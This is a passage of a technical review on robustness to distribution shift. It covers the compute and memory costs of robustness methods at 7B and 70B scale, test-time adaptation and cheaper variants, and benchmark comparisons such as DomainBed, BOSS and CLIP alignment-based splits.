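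### A worked example at 7 and 70 billion parameters

Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model and a 70B model on 2 trillion tokens each. The runs take $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ and $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a peak speed of about 900 trillion FLOPs per second and 80 GB of memory, according to *VRAM Estimation*. EleutherAI's *transformer math* calculates training time by dividing the computation by the speed the hardware actually reaches, which is assumed to be 40% of the peak in the table.

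| Method | FLOPs | Multiple of ERM | GPU-hours at 7B | GPU-hours at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, or Group DRO with known groups | $6ND$ | 1 | 65,000 | 650,000 |
| Adversarial training, 1 step | $10ND$ | 1.7 | 108,000 | 1.1 million |
| Two full training stages | $12ND$ | 2 | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| Worst-group training with an equal-sized reference | $14ND$ | 2.3 | 151,000 | 1.5 million |
| Ensemble of five | $30ND$ | 5 | 324,000 | 3.2 million |
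| Adversarial training, 10 steps | $46ND$ | 7.7 | 497,000 | 5.0 million |

At an assumed \$2 per GPU-hour, ten-step adversarial training raises the cost from \$130,000 to \$1 million for the smaller model and from \$1.3 million to \$10 million for the larger one. The cost rises by the same factor at both sizes, so the relative cost of these methods does not grow with scale.

The developer could also use the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model. With 7.7 times the computation, that model could have 2.8 times as many parameters and train on 2.8 times as many tokens. A robustness method that needs this much computation has to beat the larger model under shift, which is harder than beating ERM at the same size.

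The multiples also apply only to the phase of training that uses the method. Ten-step adversarial fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens, a thousandth of the pre-training data, would take less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

Training at 4 bytes per number takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. That makes 112 GB for the 7B model and 1,120 GB for the 70B model, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. A frozen reference model at 2 bytes per parameter adds 14 GB or 140 GB, so holding the larger one takes at least two H100s. Some adversarial training recipes also keep a running average of the weights. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that this doubles the memory for weights. At 4 bytes per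 parameter, the extra copy takes 28 GB or 280 GB.

In both cases the copy increases training memory by at most a quarter. But a mixture of experts needs memory for all its parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. A second copy of Kimi K3 at 2 bytes per parameter would take 5.6 terabytes, the memory of 70 H100s.

### The cost of hyperparameter search

Method papers often report the compute for a single training run, but choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, takes additional runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that treats this choice as part of the method. For each algorithm and test domain, they trained 20 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They repeated the entire study three times because one algorithm can beat another through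 a lucky draw. For a dataset with four domains, this is $4 \times 20 \times 3 = 240$ runs per algorithm, and one of their three rules for picking the best model requires more runs. Across nine algorithms and seven datasets, they trained 45,900 networks, none larger than a ResNet-50.

At the prices above, 240 pre-training runs of the 7B model would take 15.6 million GPU-hours and cost \$31 million, even for ERM. A single search of 20 runs, with no repeats and one test domain, would cost twice as much as training the 70B model once.

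Fine-tuning is far cheaper. Training the 7B model for three passes over a dataset the size of MultiNLI, at about ten million tokens per pass, takes about one GPU-hour. The 240 runs then cost less than \$500, and the 5,100 runs per method in the full DomainBed study would cost about \$10,000. Compute is therefore not a major obstacle to careful comparisons of fine-tuning methods at this size, although the price would rise in proportion to the size of the dataset.

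In pre-training, developers have to tune on small models and carry the settings over. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this practice for choosing the mix of training data and notes that it assumes the candidate mixtures rank in much the same order for small and large models. Tuning a robustness penalty this way would similarly assume that its best strength doesn't change with model size. If it does change, developers would learn this only after training the large model.

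### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation moves part of the cost from training to use. With no labels to learn from, the method needs an objective based on the model's own predictions. A common choice is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), for example, adapts OpenAI's CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". For each test image, TPT

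1. creates 63 altered copies, for 64 views in all;
2. keeps the views on which CLIP is most confident;
3. averages the predictions for those views and adjusts the numbers that encode the text, by gradient descent, to lower the entropy of the average;
4. classifies the image with the adjusted text.

Lowering the entropy makes the predictions for the views match, but they may all be wrong. TPT is episodic, meaning it starts afresh with each image, while online methods carry over information from earlier images.

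TPT runs each image through the network 64 times instead of once, but the measured slowdown depends heavily on the setup. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that TPT took 441.5 seconds per 1,000 images, about six times as long as CLIP without adaptation, and that memory use rose from 1.4 to 14.7 GB. In *BayesTTA* (2025), TPT took 9,078 seconds for 70,000 images, about 60 times as long as the 150 seconds for plain CLIP, but CLIP processed 128 images at a time in that test and TPT could process only one. Services that run large models also process many queries together, so the slowdown they would see is probably closer to 60 times than to six.

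Adaptation can be slow even when it adjusts only a few parameters, because it may still require backpropagation through the network. *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 5 milliseconds for a forward pass and 25 milliseconds for an adaptation step of Tent, which lowers prediction entropy by adjusting only the normalization layers. A step of CoTTA, which also averages predictions over 32 altered copies of the input, took 140 milliseconds. Predicting with the updated model adds another forward pass.

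A language model with $N$ parameters that updates all its weights on each query before answering would use $6N$ FLOPs per token for the update and $2N$ for a second forward pass. The total is four times the $2N$ of ordinary processing. If every user ends up with different weights, the service also can't process their queries in one batch. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes full test-time updates of billion-parameter models as impractical because of memory, computation and delay.

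One way to reduce compute is to adapt less often. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some test inputs contribute more to adaptation than others, so a method can skip those that contribute less. *TTA-Vid* (2026) adapts a 2B video model once, on 32 samples, and then uses it for all 625 questions of a benchmark. The whole procedure took 12,097 seconds and reached 57.0% accuracy. Self-consistency, which samples several answers to each question and takes the most common one, took 18,617 seconds and reached 55.0%. Adapting once makes sense only if later queries resemble those used for adaptation.

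The gains from adaptation vary widely. Sheng and colleagues compared 15 methods under uniform conditions and found that most newer ones improved little on TPT. One of the better methods on shifted versions of ImageNet was ZERO, which needs no gradients and takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions on different views of an image. It raised CLIP's average accuracy on four such datasets from 57.2% to 62.5%. SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, started higher and gained almost as much, going from 67.3% to 72.4%. On ten more specialized datasets, covering subjects such as pet breeds and aircraft, six of the seven methods lowered SigLIP's accuracy, and the seventh, TPT, raised it by only 0.2 points. Higher accuracy often came with less reliable confidence estimates.

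The largest network in that comparison was a ViT-B. For the larger ViT-L/14, *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports gains consistent with those on smaller networks, and *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method beat every method it was compared with on corrupted images. Both papers evaluate their own methods, and CLIP with a ViT-L/14 still has fewer than half a billion parameters.

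The kind of shift may matter more than the size. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), the unadapted model scored 62.3% on the WILDS tumor patches. The SHOT method raised this to 80.3%, while the Tent method left it unchanged. On the WILDS toxic comments, SHOT reduced the score from 55.4% to 13.9%, and Tent again left it unchanged. A developer who does not know which shift to expect would struggle to choose between them.

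Evidence from much larger models comes from language tasks. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that does not change the model's weights on models from 3B to 235B parameters. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain fell from 13.2 points at 3B to 4.9 at 70B. The method still removed 41% to 54% of the errors in models of 32B and above, so the gain shrank mostly because larger models had fewer errors to remove. GSM8k does not isolate a particular distribution shift, so these results are better evidence about adaptation in general than about robustness.

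Another option is to put many labeled examples in the prompt. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compared an 8B and a 70B Llama model on sorting bank customers' questions by topic. The 70B model did better with a small or moderate number of examples, but its accuracy dropped with the longest prompts, and the 8B model caught up. Long prompts also take more computation. Adding a hundred 50-token examples to a 50-token question multiplies the computation needed to process it by about a hundred, unless the service stores the results of processing the examples and reuses them.

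### Cheaper variants and what they give up

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the model's weight matrices and train a small correction to each. This saves a lot of memory, because frozen weights need no stored gradients or optimizer averages. At 2 bytes per frozen weight, the 7B model needs 14 GB plus a little for the adapters, instead of 112 GB. LoRA saves much less computation. Training skips most of the weight gradients but still needs the forward pass and the input gradients, so it takes about $4ND$ operations instead of $6ND$. For ten-step adversarial training, the total only falls from $46ND$ to about $44ND$. LoRA also restricts the model to changing in a limited number of directions. For adaptation during use, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* lists as open questions how to stop adapters from drifting and whether each domain needs its own.

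Last-layer retraining saves far more computation. The developer runs each training example through the frozen model once, stores the resulting embedding (the list of numbers that the model computes for it) and trains a linear classifier on the stored embeddings. The main computation is a single forward pass over the data, $2ND$, however many hyperparameter settings the developer tries. Twenty fine-tuning runs of three passes each would require $360ND$. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) aims to improve robustness by training the last layer on data with balanced groups. Rebalancing is more likely to keep its effect there than in a fully trained network because the last layer has so few trainable parameters.

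A slightly more flexible option is an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms each frozen embedding before classification. Zhang and Ré, in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, found that ordinary adapter training could leave members of the same class far apart if they belonged to different groups. Their contrastive method takes examples that CLIP misclassifies without further training ("zero-shot"), pulls their embeddings towards those of correctly classified examples of the same class, and pushes them away from the nearest examples of other classes. The adapter has about 1% as many trainable parameters as a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP with a ViT-L/14. For DFR, it shows the better of two versions on each dataset.

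| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 25.7% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| Last layer, ordinary training | 65.9% | 28.3% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Last layer, DFR | 65.9% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Adapter, ordinary training | 78.4% | 36.7% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Contrastive adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 82.2% |

The contrastive adapter did best on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have spurious correlations and rare groups. Ordinary training of the last layer did better on the other two datasets, where groups are subclasses or come from different sources. Averaged over all four, the contrastive adapter led the next best method by 12.4 points with a CLIP ResNet-50 and by 4.1 points with the ViT-L/14. The lead also shrank as a share of the remaining errors, from about 32% to 20%, so the ViT-L/14's higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the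 decline. Two backbones are too few to establish a trend.

Methods that work on frozen embeddings can only use information that pre-training has already encoded in them. They also still need some group labels. Zhang and Ré inferred the groups in the training data from the model's zero-shot mistakes, but they used labeled groups in the validation data to choose hyperparameters.

The simplest way to reduce the compute used in adversarial training is to take one attack step instead of many, which takes 1.7 times the compute of ERM. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that this can work if the attack starts from a random alteration of the image. On CIFAR-10, the paper's best single-step model classified 46.1% of attacked images correctly after 12 minutes of training, while a seven-step model with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% after 69 minutes. But single-step training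 can fail completely. With a larger step size, accuracy on attacked images fell to 0%, while accuracy on unaltered images was 86%. A developer would have to test against a stronger attack throughout a long run to notice this in time.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid even the extra computation of single-step training. Their method uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the altered images, and trains on each batch several times in a row so that the alterations can build up. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training, and the model was about as robust as one from seven-step training. To keep the total number of updates constant, the method makes one eighth as many passes over the data. This is acceptable for CIFAR-10, where ordinary training makes many passes, but in single-pass pre-training the model would train on only an eighth of the tokens.

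Language models pose a further problem because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack has to try out replacements. An attack with 100 rounds of 100 candidates each (invented numbers) needs 10,000 forward passes per training example, which makes training take more than 3,000 times as much compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also attributes the high compute requirements to attacks on tokens.

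*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) describes a method that alters token embeddings instead of the tokens themselves, which allows ordinary gradient steps and takes orders of magnitude less compute. In tests on five models with 2B to 7B parameters, it also made the models considerably more robust to attacks that use real text. However, an altered embedding need not correspond to any actual word, so the model trains against a different attack from the one it will face. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a later method, MixAT, improved on embedding-only training by adding some attacks on real tokens, with a comparable running time.

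## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

Many of the accuracy gains in the previous section were reported by researchers testing their own method. They may tune the new method more carefully than the baselines, or copy the baselines' figures from older work that used a smaller network. Several groups have instead rerun many methods on the same data, with the same starting network and tuning rules. In most of these comparisons, the gains over ERM shrink or disappear.

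### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare ERM with eight specialized methods for domain generalization. Each of its seven image datasets has several domains. The domains in PACS are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and those in Terra Incognita are wildlife cameras in different places. Each domain served in turn as the test domain, while the networks trained on the others. The network was a ResNet-50, except on two datasets of handwritten digits.

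ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL, the best specialized method, averaged 67.2%, while IRM averaged 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. The two digit datasets shrink the differences between these averages, because every method scored about 98% on one and 52% on the other. Without them, ERM averaged 63.8%, CORAL 64.1% and Group DRO 61.8%. Most of the gap between Group DRO and ERM comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%.

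ERM also beat the best published results of specialized methods, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this is due to their larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that some of the other methods might overtake ERM with the same changes. Most earlier work on PACS had used a ResNet-18, which has less than half as many parameters as a ResNet-50. The specialized methods' advantage disappeared when the network grew, but the augmentation and tuning changed at the same time.

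A method can also fail because nobody can find the right hyperparameters for it. On the colored digits, the link between color and label differs between domains, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when hyperparameters were chosen on data from the training domains, but IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when they were chosen on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the second procedure a valid test, because in practice a developer has no labeled data from the unseen domain. But it shows that some of the IRM networks were much better than the one a developer would have picked.

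### Natural shifts in images

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used a robustness method and 30 were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. Most of the robustness methods produced no effective robustness on natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

More training data was the main exception, but it helped only a little. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images, nearly 800 times the size of the standard training set, had 1.5 points. Two models trained on the same 300 million images had 1.1 and −0.2 points.

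Adversarially trained models showed large effective robustness to one kind of natural shift, small changes between neighboring video frames. It averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average less accurate on the shifted frames than those trained without the method, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. Their accuracy on unshifted frames was low enough that they did worse on the shifted frames even while exceeding the accuracy the trend predicts.

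### Question answering and other language tasks

The results for language models are similar. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Most of the models learned the task from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and all were tested on 15 other datasets, with texts ranging from Amazon reviews to medical articles. RXF and FreeLB, two fine-tuning methods that apply adversarial training to language models, did not noticeably improve effective robustness. LoRA and other methods that train few parameters were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

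Models that were not fine-tuned, with or without a few examples in the prompt, were well above the trend. This means they had greater effective robustness, but not necessarily higher accuracy. The best fine-tuned model scored about the same on the other datasets as the best model with examples in its prompt, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, the models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness.

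Among BERT and GPT-2 models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, effective robustness was not strongly related to size. The paper's main text does not give the sizes of the models trained with RXF and FreeLB, so the collection's wide range of sizes does not show how those two methods scale.

The test data may have been too similar to the training data for a robustness method to matter. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found this problem in earlier language benchmarks. They fine-tuned T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, so the change to film reviews did not lower its score. It scored 47.4% on DynaSent, which contains sentences that people wrote to mislead a model.

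The BOSS benchmark has 20 datasets across five tasks, including detecting toxic comments and finding names in text. Its test datasets were chosen to come from different sources, differ in meaning from the training data and cause large drops in accuracy. Five established robustness methods, applied to T5-large and the similarly small DeBERTa-large, helped slightly in some cases but gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on these datasets had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling does not explain the result. However, some of the shifts may be too severe for any training method to fix.

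Yuan and colleagues also tested larger language models, including LLaMA and GPT-3.5. With examples in the prompt, these did better than the fine-tuned models on the shifted data but worse on data like the fine-tuned models' training set. The results for the smaller models also show a limit of effective robustness. In one case, where models were trained on MultiNLI sentence pairs and tested on harder pairs, OOD accuracy first fell as ID accuracy rose and then climbed again. A straight line cannot describe that relationship, so effective robustness has no clear meaning there.

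### Data augmentation against purpose-built methods

Real data often shift in several ways at once. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 approaches on combinations of shifts, using more than 100,000 models. They made most of the shifts from datasets with labeled attributes. For instance, a training set of celebrity photographs could tie gender to hair color in 99% of images and leave out every smiling face, while the test set contained all combinations equally often. They also used three real datasets from WILDS: camera-trap photographs of animals, satellite images and the tumor patches.

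Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. Spurious correlations were the hardest kind, and adding another shift to one barely lowered accuracy further.

All the methods ran on a ResNet-18, which has about 12 million parameters. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, relative to a plain ResNet-18. Pre-training here means training on ImageNet first.

| | Controlled data, no pre-training | Controlled data, pre-trained | Real data, no pre-training | Real data, pre-trained |
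|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 (accuracy) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Simple augmentation | +7.4 | +2.2 | −2.7 | +6.7 |
| Removing spurious correlations | +2.3 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Worst-group methods | −0.8 | −3.1 | −9.6 | +1.6 |
| Generalizing from one domain | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +6.1 |
| Invariance methods | −1.9 | −0.5 | −6.3 | +2.3 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation, such as random crops and color changes, works best overall. The results on controlled data clearly support this. The evidence is weaker on real data with pre-training, where methods for generalizing from a single domain came within about half a point of augmentation.

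The effect of pre-training on the gains is more relevant to scaling, and it shows that a stronger starting point can make a method either more or less useful. On controlled data, pre-training reduced augmentation's gain from 7.4 points to 2.2, partly because the plain network had fewer errors left to fix. The methods against spurious correlations helped without pre-training but hurt with it, which having fewer errors to fix can't explain alone. Two of these three methods change the network's architecture, which may make it a poor fit for weights trained in the standard one. On real data, augmentation lowered accuracy without pre-training and raised it with pre-training.

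A larger network without any robustness method did about as well as a small one with augmentation. On the real datasets, a plain pre-trained ResNet-101 reached 67.5%, while a ResNet-18 with augmentation averaged 68.3%. The ResNet-101 has nearly four times as many parameters.

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven large pre-trained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, giving them only the image and the possible labels. The models averaged 82.3% on the controlled data but only 32.2% on the real data. GPT-4o scored about 52% on the camera-trap images, 26% on the satellite images and 58% on the tumor patches, where guessing gives 50%. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, got 49% of simple colored shapes right with one prompt and 86% with another.

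The ResNets had trained on labeled camera-trap, satellite and tumor images, while the large models had received no training on those tasks, so these scores do not show that large models are less robust than small ones. A fair test of scale would require fine-tuning both on the same images. The large models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Splitting test images by their alignment in CLIP

Since DomainBed, researchers on domain generalization have mostly moved from networks pretrained on ImageNet to CLIP, and their scores have risen sharply. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined whether the methods had improved or CLIP had just supplied better features. They tested the methods separately on images that CLIP handles well before fine-tuning and on images that it handles badly.

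CLIP converts an image $I$ and a text $T$ into embeddings, $f_I(I)$ and $f_T(T)$, and its training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions towards the same direction. For each test image, Teterwak and colleagues take the text "a photo of a ..." with the correct label filled in, and compute

$$\text{AlignmentScore}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I) \cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\| \, \|f_T(T)\|}.$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It can in principle reach 1, but nearly all the scores in these datasets are below 0.4. Because the score comes from the original CLIP model, it measures the effect of pre-training, not fine-tuning.

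They computed the score for every image in five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because many were mislabeled, and images scoring above 0.40, because the picture often contained the label as written text, which would have tested reading instead of object recognition. They then split the rest at 0.21, calling images above this value "in-pretraining" and images below it "out-of-pretraining". The second name is a little misleading, because CLIP may have trained on very similar images without learning to match them to the right label.

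They first tested the more obvious explanation that a method succeeds on a test image if the pre-training data contain a similar one. They searched 400 million pre-training images for each test image's nearest neighbor and found some exact duplicates, but similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. When they split PACS by similarity, accuracy on the two parts was 97.2% and 95.6%, whereas splitting it by alignment score left every fine-tuning method at least 10 points worse on the poorly aligned part.

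The fine-tuning methods all started from the same OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP whose image network is a ViT-B/16 with about 86 million parameters. Most of the successful ones try to keep what pre-training learned:

- MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to CLIP's.
- Model parameter averaging (MPA) averages the parameters over most of the training run.
- VL2V-SD trains the network to reproduce a mixture of CLIP's image and text outputs.
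- CLIPood averages the original and fine-tuned weights, and uses CLIP's text embeddings to restrain the outputs.

The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. The last column covers all images, including the discarded ones.

| Method | Year | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | – | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | – | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
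| CORAL | 2016 | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO | 2022 | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MPA | 2022 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| MIRO and MPA together | 2022 | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 2023 | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| VL2V-SD | 2024 | 81.6% | 53.7% | 74.9% |
| Training on the test domain too | – | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

The last row is a reference model trained on labeled images from every domain, including the test domain, so it faced no new domain. On well-aligned images, the best methods came close to it, and on PACS and Office-Home they did slightly better. On poorly aligned images, they trailed it by more than 18 points. Newer methods had no clear advantage there. CLIPood scored 57.1% and the two methods from 2022 scored 57.2% in combination, although CLIPood beat each of them alone by at least 4 points.

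Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit features learned in pre-training and fail to learn new ones that generalize. To test how much the methods could learn without CLIP, they also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights with MPA. It averaged 28.0%, compared with 73.6% for MPA with CLIP. The two networks also have different architectures, but that probably could not explain most of the gap.

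The camera-trap dataset provides the strongest evidence for their conclusion. CLIPood classified only 19.9% of the dataset's poorly aligned images correctly, against 83.2% for the reference model. The images evidently contain enough information to identify the animals, but CLIPood did not learn to use it from the other cameras. Without this dataset, CLIPood's shortfall drops from 18.7 points to 7.6 on poorly aligned images and from 6.3 to 0.4 on well-aligned ones. The contrast between the two kinds of image remains but is much smaller in absolute terms.

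Part of the low accuracy on poorly aligned images is unrelated to the methods. Objects in these images tend to be small or to share the scene with other prominent things. Some labels are still wrong. In samples of images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, the error rate was 23% for the camera traps and 11% for DomainNet. Even the reference model did 15.2 points worse on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones, about half of the 30.9-point gap for OpenCLIP without fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the dividing line of 0.21 because a fine-tuned model's accuracy began to rise there, so the choice itself contributes to the gap between the two groups. They describe it as somewhat subjective and released the scores so that others could set a different line.

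CLIPood improved on the original model by 9.0 points on the poorly aligned images and by 5.7 points on the well-aligned ones. On PACS, it corrected 62 of the 160 poorly aligned images that the original model had misclassified, and misclassified only 15 that the original had got right. On well-aligned images, it corrected 70 and introduced 179 new errors. So on PACS, fine-tuning helped with poorly aligned images and did slight harm on well-aligned ones. The claim that the methods leave a large shortfall on hard images is well supported, but the claim that they learn almost nothing new is too strong.

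The ERM baseline may also have been too weak. It scored 6 points below the model without any fine-tuning, so a method could beat it by 6 points by leaving CLIP unchanged. It was also less than 2 points above DomainBed's ResNet-50 on the same five datasets. Teterwak and colleagues used recommended settings for each method and did not repeat DomainBed's hyperparameter search. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of CLIP's knowledge and made ERM a much stronger baseline.

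### Shifts on which specialized methods helped

ERM does not always perform best, even with more careful tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained 1,330 models from seven pre-trained networks, each a ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, and chose hyperparameters for each setting by grid search. They compared Group DRO and CORAL with ERM under several kinds of augmentation, including GroupMix, which blends pairs of images and gives rare groups more weight. The table shows averages over the seven networks.

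| Dataset | Measure | ERM, standard augmentation | ERM, GroupMix | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 82.5 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Satellite images | Worst-group accuracy | 36.6 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| Tumor patches | OOD accuracy | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Camera traps | OOD macro F1 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 37.0 |
| DomainNet | OOD accuracy | 45.8 | 44.2 | 37.8 | 45.7 |

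(Macro F1 is an average over species that counts rare ones as much as common ones.)

Group DRO was the best method on Waterbirds for six of the seven networks. This result is meaningful because ERM was trained on batches with equal numbers of images from each group, which already helped it somewhat. CORAL was the best method on the camera traps for most networks, but by a small margin. The other differences in favor of the specialized methods were less than a point.

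Outside its intended use, Group DRO halved the score on the camera traps and lowered it by 8 points on DomainNet, close to the 7.5 points it lost there in DomainBed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method suits small datasets. Another plausible reason is that Group DRO protects only groups that appear in training, while the camera-trap test images come from new cameras and the DomainNet test images are in new styles.

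Among the seven networks, Group DRO helped less after pre-training on more data, for both ViT and ResNet-50. With a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labeled images, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM's 76.3% to 87.0%. With the same architecture pre-trained on 14 million images, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6%. The gain fell from 10.7 points to 4.1, and the share of errors removed fell from 45% to 36%. For ResNet-50, that share fell from 36% to 22%. The ViT with more pre-training data was more accurate with ERM (88.5%) than the ViT with less was with Group DRO (87.0%). But Group DRO still helped after the larger pre-training, and combining the two gave the best results.

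CORAL does not follow this pattern. On DomainNet, the larger pre-training set increased CORAL's gain from 0.3 to 4.7 points with a ViT, but turned a gain of 0.6 points into a loss of 1.0 with a ResNet-50. The effect of better pre-training on specialized methods evidently varies, even on a single dataset.

### What one backbone size can show

A comparison at a single model size is good evidence about that size. It can expose a weak baseline, as DomainBed did, and reveal which shifts a method handles, as the Group DRO results do. A developer who plans to fine-tune a ViT-B/16 can use rankings obtained at that size more or less directly. But the comparison cannot show how a method's benefit changes with size. A method that gains 3 points with one network might gain 6 with a smaller one and zero with a larger one, or the reverse.

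Comparing two separate studies does not show whether the gain over ERM grows with scale. On the same five DomainBed datasets, the best method beat ERM by 0.3 points with a ResNet-50 in one study and by 12.6 points with CLIP in the other. But the CLIP network has only about three and a half times as many parameters, and the pre-training data, the methods and the tuning of ERM also changed. CORAL, the only specialized method in both studies, was 0.3 points ahead of ERM in the first and 0.5 points behind in the second, so its results give no sign that the gain grows.

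The datasets may also leave little room for a larger model to improve. Excluding the camera traps, CLIPood was only 2.4 points behind the reference model trained on the test domain. If a larger network with ordinary training reached the same level, a robustness method could barely improve its score on these datasets, even if the method still helped on harder data.

None of the comparisons that reran image methods used a main backbone larger than a ViT-B/16. Kimi K3 has more than 30,000 times as many parameters as that model. The results give good reason to doubt that specialized methods are generally better than well-tuned ordinary training, but they cannot show how any one method scales. Measuring that requires testing networks of several sizes from one family, pre-training them all on the same data, and tuning ERM and the method separately at each size.

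## Experiments that vary the pre-trained model and the way it is fine-tuned

Several experiments use the same test data but change the backbone, its pre-training data or the fine-tuning procedure. They show how much robustness comes from pre-training alone and whether robustness methods still help with a better backbone.

### Where pre-training helps

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the trend between ID and OOD accuracy on 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. They then measured the effective robustness of 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is how far their OOD accuracy was above this trend. The largest model had 1 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80 points. But on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings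 of the same kinds of objects, some were far above the trend.

They explain the difference with a linear classifier trained on logistic loss. Suppose some features never vary in the training data, so that all training inputs lie in a subspace $W_{ref}$. Gradient descent from initial weights $w_{init}$ then converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{ref} + \text{proj}_{W_{ref}^{\perp}} w_{init}.$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights that acts on directions missing from the training data. Every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes this part.

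For example, suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has one weight for shape, one for an indoor background and one for darkness. All training photographs show daylight, so the darkness feature is always 0 and training never changes its weight. A night photograph has a darkness value of 2, its other features contribute 1.5 to the score, and a positive score is correct. If the darkness weight started at −1, the total is −0.5, which is wrong. If pre-training had already brought that weight to 0, the total is 1.5, which is correct. The training data determine the weight on the indoor background, so pre-training makes no difference to it.

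The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly. It also applies best to small models. In an over-parameterized model, even a new photograph of a familiar kind has details outside the training subspace, so the initial weights can affect how the model classifies it. This is why a strong initial preference for shape could survive fine-tuning in the earlier bird example.

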